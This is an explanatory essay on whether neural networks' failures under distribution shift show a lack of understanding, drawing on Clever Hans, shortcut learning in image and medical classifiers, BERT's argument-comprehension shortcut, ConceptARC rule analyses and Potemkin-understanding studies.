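# Does a lack of robustness show that deep learning does not understand its inputs?

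## What is the argument from fragile performance to a lack of understanding?

Deep learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, called a neural network, learns a skill from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Such networks now translate between languages, recognise objects in photographs and solve research problems in mathematics. They also fail, sometimes badly, when a task changes in a way that looks irrelevant. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) describes two opposite reactions to this record. One is that the networks' successes seem to require understanding, and the other is that their failures seem to rule it out. The second reaction rests on the robustness argument, according to which a model's failure under changed conditions should lower our confidence that it has the ability its successes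 suggested. People reasoned this way before there were computers, and the standard precedent is a case involving a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to calculate, read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks in September 1904 and found none. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, was given the job of finding out what the horse was doing.

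In *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, Pfungst explains his plan to set Hans problems whose answers nobody present knew. If Hans still answered correctly, he could think for himself, as von Osten believed. If Hans failed, that conclusion would be unjustified, and the natural inference would be that he depended on some signal from the people around him.

Hans usually failed when nobody present knew the answer. In one series of tests, Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody could see the card. In another series, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the test knowing the answer.

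To find the signal, Pfungst planned to block the horse's senses one at a time. He began with sight, and the results made it unnecessary to block the others. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the drop. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. If they were counted as trials in which he could not see the questioner, as von Osten counted them, his score without sight would have been about half. Pfungst notes that several observers drew the wrong conclusion from tests of this kind.

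The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right count, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this, and spectators who hadn't learned what to look for never noticed it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

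By the end, Pfungst had a list of failures and a rival explanation for all the earlier successes, which he could use to produce wrong answers at will. A writer in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* had guessed at something similar in 1904. In a passage that Pfungst reprints, the writer suggested that von Osten had tried in good faith to teach the horse arithmetic, but it had learned "something quite different".

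### Training, testing and robustness

Researchers now call what Hans learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works under the usual test conditions but fails under changes that wouldn't break the rule the teacher or designer intended. Knowing what training does helps explain how a neural network could learn one.

A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Freeborn's example is a network that decides whether a picture shows a cat. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters as a list of 784 numbers, *x*. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, and between layers it usually applies some simple non-linear step, most often replacing every negative number with zero. With a single intermediate layer the whole computation is

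*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ · max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

where the *W*s and *b*s are the parameters and the result is a score for "cat". During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It does this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure mentions whiskers or ears. Any combination of parameters that brings the error down will do, including one that responds to the sofas on which people tend to photograph cats.

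A low error on the training examples shows very little about whether a network has learned a regularity. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned to reproduce labels that had been assigned at random. There was no regularity to find, so the networks can only have stored the examples. For this reason, researchers hold back some examples as test data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, used to score and compare models.

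Test items usually come from the same source as the training examples. For instance, researchers collect a large set of photographs, train a network on most of them and test it on the rest. This is a same-distribution test (called "i.i.d." in the literature, for "independent and identically distributed"). It can expose a network that has only memorised its training pictures, because the test pictures are new, but not one that relies on sofas, because the new pictures have sofas in them too.

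Catching that requires an out-of-distribution test, which includes a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model is given later. Robustness is the degree to which a model's performance holds up when its inputs change in ways that should not change the right answer. Freeborn recounts a simple case from cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2018 trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

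Von Osten's exhibitions were in effect repeated same-distribution tests. Spectators brought new questions every day, but the questioner always knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Pfungst introduced a distribution shift by changing those conditions.

### What "understanding" could mean

Whether failure under a shift is evidence against understanding depends on what understanding is. Many philosophers who work on the topic tie it to abilities. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding* against treating understanding as a form of know-how, but reports considerable agreement that understanding why something is so involves being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions.

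Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, illustrates the idea with a spilled cup of coffee. Suppose a reliable witness tells you that the coffee spilled because a woman's knee knocked the table. You now know the cause, but you might still be unable to say whether the coffee would also have spilled with a harder knock, or with no knock at all. If so, Grimm thinks, you fall short of understanding why it spilled. Grasping how things depend on one another means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would, or would not, lead to changes elsewhere.

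The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several relatives of this view. For Catherine Elgin and others, people who grasp how things connect can apply what they grasp to new cases, as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Alison Hills says that understanding requires "cognitive control", the ability to work with the relation between claims, for instance by drawing further inferences from it. Someone may accept on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet lack this control because they have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa question whether these abilities are special to understanding. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge needs abilities too, since I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it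 been green. A sceptic of this kind can still accept that someone who cannot cope with changed circumstances does not understand.

Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies this tradition to language models (networks trained to continue text) and adds the requirement that a system that understands should be able to tell the situations where a pattern holds from those where it breaks down. His experiments also suggest that a model can have one of the abilities on the philosophers' list without another. When a language model chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its stated reasons matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. When it adjusted the training of a neural network, its choices helped 60% of the time and its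 reasons matched the measured changes 90% of the time. Both domains are narrow, and Chacón Sartori allows for 10 to 15 points of measurement error in the figures for stated reasons. Still, anyone testing a model for understanding has to decide whether to test its choices or its explanations.

Freeborn offers a definition meant for machines from the start. He calls it thin, since it requires no consciousness, no language and no human psychology. A system understands some property of a target (say, which animal a photograph shows) to the extent that four conditions hold:

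- the system contains an internal model that is adequate to some aspect of the target;
- the internal model tracks the property without merely memorising cases;
- stable "bridge principles" link the model to the target, such as the fixed steps that turn a photograph into numbers and a score into the word "cat";
- the system can use the internal model to derive at least approximate predictions about the property.

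Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had excellent records of Mars's past positions and could predict its position for a short while by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn credits Brahe with a little understanding and Kepler with more.

The condition about memorising is where robustness comes in. Freeborn first contrasts memorising with compression. If *L* stands for the length of a description, a hypothesis *H* compresses a body of data *D* when

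*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

that is, when stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves unexplained takes less space than listing the data outright. A lookup table achieves no compression, since it grows with every new example. But compression alone is not enough, and shortcuts show why. "Tap until the head jerks" is a wonderfully short rule that covered almost every question von Osten ever asked.

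So Freeborn proposes a robustness test as well. Take a set of changes that alter a situation while leaving the property in question as it was: a different background or different lighting, if the property is the kind of animal in the picture. For a situation *ω* and any such change *π*, the system's prediction should stay about the same:

prediction(*ω*) ≈ prediction(*π*(*ω*)).

Some degree of stability of this kind is, for Freeborn, a necessary condition for not merely memorising, and so for understanding. He does not treat it as sufficient. He also concedes that which changes belong in the set depends on the interests of whoever sets the task, which leaves room for argument about whether a given test was fair. (His own verdict is that networks often do understand, though in a fractured way.)

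On other views of understanding, evidence about robustness could not settle the matter. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts accounts of understanding by whether they require competent behaviour, the right organisation of internal states, or grounding, meaning a suitable connection between a system's representations and the world through perception or action. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the best-known sceptics about language models, base their argument on communication. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it in *Deflating Deflationism*, coherent text is evidence of understanding only if it comes from a system with a history of having to work out what other speakers meant. A model that learned by predicting the next word in text has no such history. If that is correct, a language model would lack understanding whether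 changes of wording caused it to make many mistakes or none. Nguyen observes that disputes over whether AI systems understand often depend more on such assumptions about criteria than on evidence. The robustness argument has force only for someone who thinks, as Grimm and Freeborn do, that understanding ought to show in what a system can do.

### The argument in three steps

Grzankowski and colleagues introduce the argument with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that she has mastered arithmetic. Then other instructors test her, and she scores no better than chance. This would be strange if she understood arithmetic, so the tutor considers other explanations for her good marks. Perhaps she cheated, or the tutor kept reusing questions and she memorized the answers.

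Put generally, for a model *M* and a capability *C*, the reasoning runs:

1. If *M* has *C*, then *M* should perform robustly on every type of task for which *C* is enough.
2. *M* fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that *M* has *C*, because *C* is no longer the best explanation of *M*'s successes.

The conclusion is weaker than people often make it. Step 1 is believable only as a claim about what usually happens, since people sometimes fail at things they are able to do. An accountant who slips on a sum late in the evening can still add. A single failure would prove that a system lacks the ability only if step 1 were a strict law that systems with the ability never fail. Without such a law, failures can only make us less confident that the system has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues word the conclusion this way, saying that we should "lower our credence".

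In step 3, the new results give the tutor a reason to think that something other than ability produced the student's marks. If the marks were the only evidence of ability, the tutor now has about as much reason to believe in it as before the first test. If the tutor had also watched the student work through unfamiliar problems at the blackboard, the bad results from other instructors would be puzzling, but they would not simply cancel that evidence.

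### How much should one failure count?

A small calculation shows what the argument can deliver. Suppose that before a test we think it equally likely that a model understands the task and that it uses a shortcut. Let *U* stand for understanding, *S* for the shortcut and *F* for failing the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(*U* | *F*) = P(*F* | *U*) P(*U*) / [P(*F* | *U*) P(*U*) + P(*F* | *S*) P(*S*)].

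If models that understand their inputs fail this test 10% of the time and models that rely on shortcuts fail it 90% of the time, then out of fifty models of each kind, we would expect five of the first and forty-five of the second to fail. Only five of the fifty failures would come from models that understand, so a single failure would lower the probability that a model understands from 50% to 10%.

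If the test were so awkward that even a system that understands would fail it 60% of the time, and everything else stayed the same, thirty models that understand would fail along with forty-five shortcut users. A model that failed would then have a 40% chance (thirty out of seventy-five) of being one that understands, so the failure would hardly change our estimate.

| Failure rate if the model understands | Failure rate if it uses a shortcut | Probability of understanding after a failure | After a pass |
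|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Failing the awkward test means little, but the last column shows that passing it still raises the probability of understanding to 80%, because models that use shortcuts so rarely pass. A very hard test can therefore be a good way to show that a model has an ability, even if it is a poor way to show that a model lacks one. The bottom row covers any test that both kinds of model pass at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Same-distribution benchmarks are often of this sort. If the shortcut works on the test items, either kind of model should score high, so a high score leaves the probability unchanged.

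Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if the failures are independent. Two independent failures on the awkward test would lower the probability to about 31%, and further ones would keep lowering it. But if a model fails one item because it cannot cope with the format of the answers, it will fail the next hundred for the same reason, and those failures will add little evidence. The calculation also treats understanding as all or nothing. If Freeborn is right that it comes in degrees, *U* has to stand for some stated level of it, and a failure may rule out a high level without counting against a modest one.

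Pfungst's results were convincing because he had a good idea of how often a horse that could add would fail. Hans missed 2 of 31 sums, about 6%, when the questioners knew the answer, and that figure already includes any errors caused by tiredness or confusion. He missed 28 of 31 when the questioners didn't know the answer, which would have given a horse that could add no reason to do worse. Pfungst also alternated the two kinds of trial, so a bad day would have affected both.

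For neural networks, it is much harder to estimate how often a system that has the ability would still fail, and the dispute over the robustness argument is largely about this rate. Defenders of a model may say that the question had an awkward format, that people make mistakes on similar problems too, or that the altered items were unlike anything in its training. Each reply amounts to claiming that a system with the ability would quite often have failed as well.

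## How can a model pass a benchmark without the ability it is meant to test?

Several decision rules would usually produce the same answers on a benchmark, so a model's score doesn't show which rule it used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the range of data on which they succeed. It illustrates this with a toy problem in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

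### Stars and moons

Each picture contains one white shape. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger than the moons. A network could apply four kinds of rule to these pictures:

- Some rules fail even on the training pictures. A network that answered "star" whenever it found a white pixel would call every moon a star.
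- Some rules fit only the training pictures. A network that had merely stored each picture with its label could do no better than guess on a new one.
- Some rules also work on new pictures from the same source. Here a network could go by location, by size (counting the white pixels) or by shape.
- The intended rule is the one the designers had in mind, which is shape. It still works when the stars and moons move or change size. Location and size are shortcuts.

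Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on this problem. It did very well on new pictures from the same source. When they broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to classify pictures by the shape's location.

No same-distribution test could have revealed this, however large. Let *D* be the source of the pictures, and let *A*(*f*) be the accuracy of a rule *f* on pictures drawn from *D*. For any two rules *f* and *g*,

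|*A*(*f*) − *A*(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)),

where P is the probability that the rules give different answers for a picture *x* drawn from *D*. The inequality holds because a picture can count for one rule and against the other only if the rules disagree about it. In the stars-and-moons source, location, size and shape never disagree. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and all three rules have the same accuracy. A million more test pictures would only measure that shared accuracy more precisely.

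To separate the rules, a tester needs pictures on which they disagree. If stars and moons are equally common and the tester randomises one property at a time, the expected scores are:

| Rule | Same source as training | Location randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stored training pictures, otherwise guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Location | 100% | 50% | 100% |
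| Size | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each shift in the test data exposes only the shortcuts that fail under it. A network that counted white pixels would pass the test with randomised locations, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that it recognises shapes. The shortcuts in a toy problem are easy to list, but a photograph or a paragraph of text contains more cues than anyone can list.

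Geirhos and colleagues also point out that the training pictures give a network no way to identify which rule its designers wanted. People choose shape because they already have expectations about what stars and moons are.

### The pneumonia classifier

In real data, a shortcut and the intended rule usually disagree on some inputs, so a network can do better by combining them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network run by Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai took most of its X-rays with portable scanners, from inpatients too unstable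 to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there was also more liberal.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

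The scores for each hospital alone were also lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The network did better on the combined set because knowing the hospital helps there. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without came from the NIH. If we pick one of each at random, then in about 73% of cases the pneumonia X-ray will be from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and a rule that ranks Mount Sinai higher will be right. In another 25% both come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by guessing. A rule that uses only the hospital would therefore score about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

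A network could easily have identified the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This showed that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network had used it. To test whether it had, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the way those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

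| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the diagnosis, the network did equally well on its own benchmark and on the X-rays from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on its own benchmark and tended to do worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same for all four unbalanced sets.

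The original network had some skill at finding pneumonia in addition to using the hospital shortcut. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, where a network that could only identify the hospital would have scored 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The figure of 0.931 does not show how much the skill and the shortcut each contributed.

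Later research found the same problem in networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that these networks were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but inaccurate on images from new ones. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers often overlook the problem because they draw their test images from the same population as their training images.

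### The argument-comprehension test

In the pneumonia case, some real skill remained after the shortcut stopped working, but *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a case in which no skill remained.

Each item in the benchmark gives a reason, a claim and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. One warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do. The first makes the reason support the claim. If the second were true, people who tried to avoid Google would end up there anyway, so the reason would support the opposite claim. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing something about search engines and monopolies.

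BERT, then a new language model, chose correctly 77% of the time in the best of 20 training runs, while people with no training in the task averaged 80%. Niven and Kao found BERT's score surprising because nobody had given it the relevant knowledge and it had only 1,210 training examples.

Niven and Kao looked for words that gave the answer away and found that the strongest was "not". In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained the word, and in those items that warrant was correct 61% of the time. "Not" alone can't explain BERT's performance, because among the test items it pointed to the right warrant only 52% of the time. But many other words and word pairs also helped predict the answer. When Niven and Kao removed the reason and the claim, BERT had no argument left to comprehend, yet it still reached 71% in its best run using only the two warrants.

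Niven and Kao then balanced the cues. For every test item, they added a copy with the claim reversed, so that "Google is not a harmful monopoly" became "Google is a harmful monopoly". This also reversed which warrant was correct, so each pair of warrants now appeared twice, with a different right answer each time. A rule that considers only the warrants must choose the same one both times and is right exactly once, so its accuracy is 50% whatever words it relies on.

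BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced test and never did better than 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems right for the networks they trained. The X-ray network combined hospital cues with some grasp of pneumonia. If BERT had similarly combined word cues with even a modest grasp of the arguments, it should have stayed above chance. The result is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned from other data, since the training examples rewarded the word cues.

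BERT also relied less on "not" than the simpler networks that Niven and Kao tested. It had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. So a more capable network may find shortcuts that are harder for testers to notice.

### Right answers from unintended rules

BERT could only pick an answer, so Niven and Kao had to infer its rule from its choices. Newer models can also state a rule in words. A group led by Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute used these stated rules to check how models arrive at right answers on the ConceptARC benchmark.

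ConceptARC is a simpler benchmark based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Language models usually receive each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

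In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three models and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the example pairs in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. They compared the models' rules with rules that people wrote in an earlier study.

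In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the colour codes that appear least often, sorting them as numbers and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, although the numbers were only labels for colours. In another puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude's rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked because a partly covered shape tends to have gaps, but it would fail if the bottom shape had few gaps.

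The table shows the share of puzzles each solver got right, followed by the kinds of rules behind those answers. The models received the grids as digits and could run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
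| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

People scored slightly lower than o3, but about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The true gap could be smaller, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used a wrong rule in all of those cases, their figure would rise to 26%, though that is unlikely.

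A model's stated rule may also differ from the rule it applied. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, a model's choices often did not match its stated reasons. Beger and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of cases. But when they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the model gave the same kind of rule every time for only about 55% of them.

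A more basic objection is that the people saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits. Digits can be sorted and compared in ways that colours cannot, and people given digits might take numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and that the rules are evidence against it whatever people would have done.

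In a small test with a later model, GPT-5.2, they also replaced each digit in the original ARC puzzles with a symbol such as "&" or "#". With the puzzles otherwise unchanged, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Or the model may simply be worse at reading grids of punctuation marks.

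An unintended rule is more likely to fail when it has to work many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. They tested only models whose parameters anyone can download. The best model solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24% of the puzzles.

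Two simple pictures of what the models were doing don't fit these numbers. If the best model had the right rule for 63% of the puzzles, applied it without error and got nothing else right, it would have solved all ten grids 63% of the time. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time. The real figure lies between these, so the model must have solved some puzzles reliably and others only in part. Partial success could mean that the model had an unintended rule that worked for some grids, or that it had the right rule and made slips. (When Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal states, they did find that puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, were grouped together.)

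### Potemkin understanding

Exams work reasonably well for people, even though people can also pass them without understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for this and argues that it may not apply to language models.

An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student could be asked. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, it is still informative because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one well-chosen question will reveal the misunderstanding.

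They make this precise as follows. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which

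if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation, because every human misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ, so a model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would may answer all of *S* correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. They conclude that a test built for people is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

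Unlike the robustness argument, which is about failing tests, this argument is about passing them. Teachers have long experience of how often students pass an exam without understanding the material, so they know roughly how strongly a pass indicates understanding, but nobody has comparable experience with language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models misunderstand concepts in strange ways. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define each one, then classify, produce and edit examples of it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked whether its words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

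The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The models also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The reported "potemkin rate" for classification is higher, at 0.55, because it is scaled so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1.

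A further experiment tested whether each model's answers were consistent. Each model generated an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. These conflicts suggest that the models were not consistently applying a mistaken version of the concept.

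A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the study. It argues that a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It adds that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no proof that any of their questions form a keystone set, and that they never gave the tasks to people. The post also objects that the rescaling makes the error rates look larger, but it overcorrects by halving all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. Even with the halved figures, the post's author accepts the results as some evidence of poor generalisation and doubts that people would do as badly.

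The missing human comparison seems the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but unlike Pfungst, they have no measured rate of ordinary failure to compare with the 40%. When they required correct classifications as well as a correct definition before crediting a model with a keystone, the model's later answers were only modestly better.

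Their definition also counts an interpretation as correct only if it matches *f*\* on every text, so a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not understand haikus. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to such all-or-nothing standards. Cognitive abilities vary by degree even among people, and if we accept that, we can't point to a model's failures and dismiss its successes.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) applied the Potemkin design to 400 of the original ARC puzzles. A model had to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. Five models from leading developers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but succeeded at all five tasks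 on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote by hand, the figure for all five tasks was 1% to 8%.

A model is more likely to fail at least once in five attempts than in one. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single task. The difference is statistically significant but small. On these puzzles, at least, most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also have revealed.

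They also report that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will usually disagree with a correct program. Still, it makes it less plausible that the models were consistently applying a different but reasonable reading of the puzzle. They did not measure how people would do on the five tasks, and the original Potemkin study had no human comparison either.

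### Performance on a dataset and the underlying ability

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lookup table could reproduce the labels of a dataset, and nobody would find that interesting. A dataset is useful as long as success on it is a good sign of some wider ability, and a benchmark's name can make this connection seem more reliable than it is. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the different paints, so their success did not depend on the ability the experimenters were studying. Geirhos and colleagues recommend applying Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to neural networks. Under this rule, researchers do not credit an animal with a higher ability when a simpler process would explain its behaviour.

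Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do under suitable conditions, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Shortcuts make a model look more competent than it is. A model can also look less competent than it is, when something other than the ability being tested causes a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2% of the ConceptARC puzzles right when it received the grids as digits and could not run code. Many of its other answers were correct grids in the wrong format, for example with brackets around the rows. When Beger and colleagues accepted these, its score rose to 72.5%.

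The effect was larger when the models were shown pictures of the grids, as the human participants had been. The score for o3 dropped from 75.6% to 29.2%, and the other two models scored below 7%. The models often got the size of a grid wrong or put objects slightly out of place. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles while solving only 5.8%. o3 stated it for 40.0%, compared with about 57% when the grids were given as digits, including puzzles it got wrong. So its ability to find the rule fell much less than its score.

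## What does it show when a model still answers correctly after the evidence is removed?

Pfungst found Hans's signal by blocking the horse's view of the questioner, which made the answers go wrong. Researchers do something similar in an ablation, where they remove part of a model or its input to see what performance depends on. With models, the surprising result is often that the answers stay correct after researchers delete something a person would need. BERT often still answered correctly when Niven and Kao deleted the arguments it was supposed to comprehend. The model must then have another way of reaching the answer, but it is less clear whether it does so in that way when nothing is missing.

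### Judging a sentence without its premise

This kind of test became common in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't determine the label, since "a man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others.

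Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test items correctly on SNLI, a large benchmark, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

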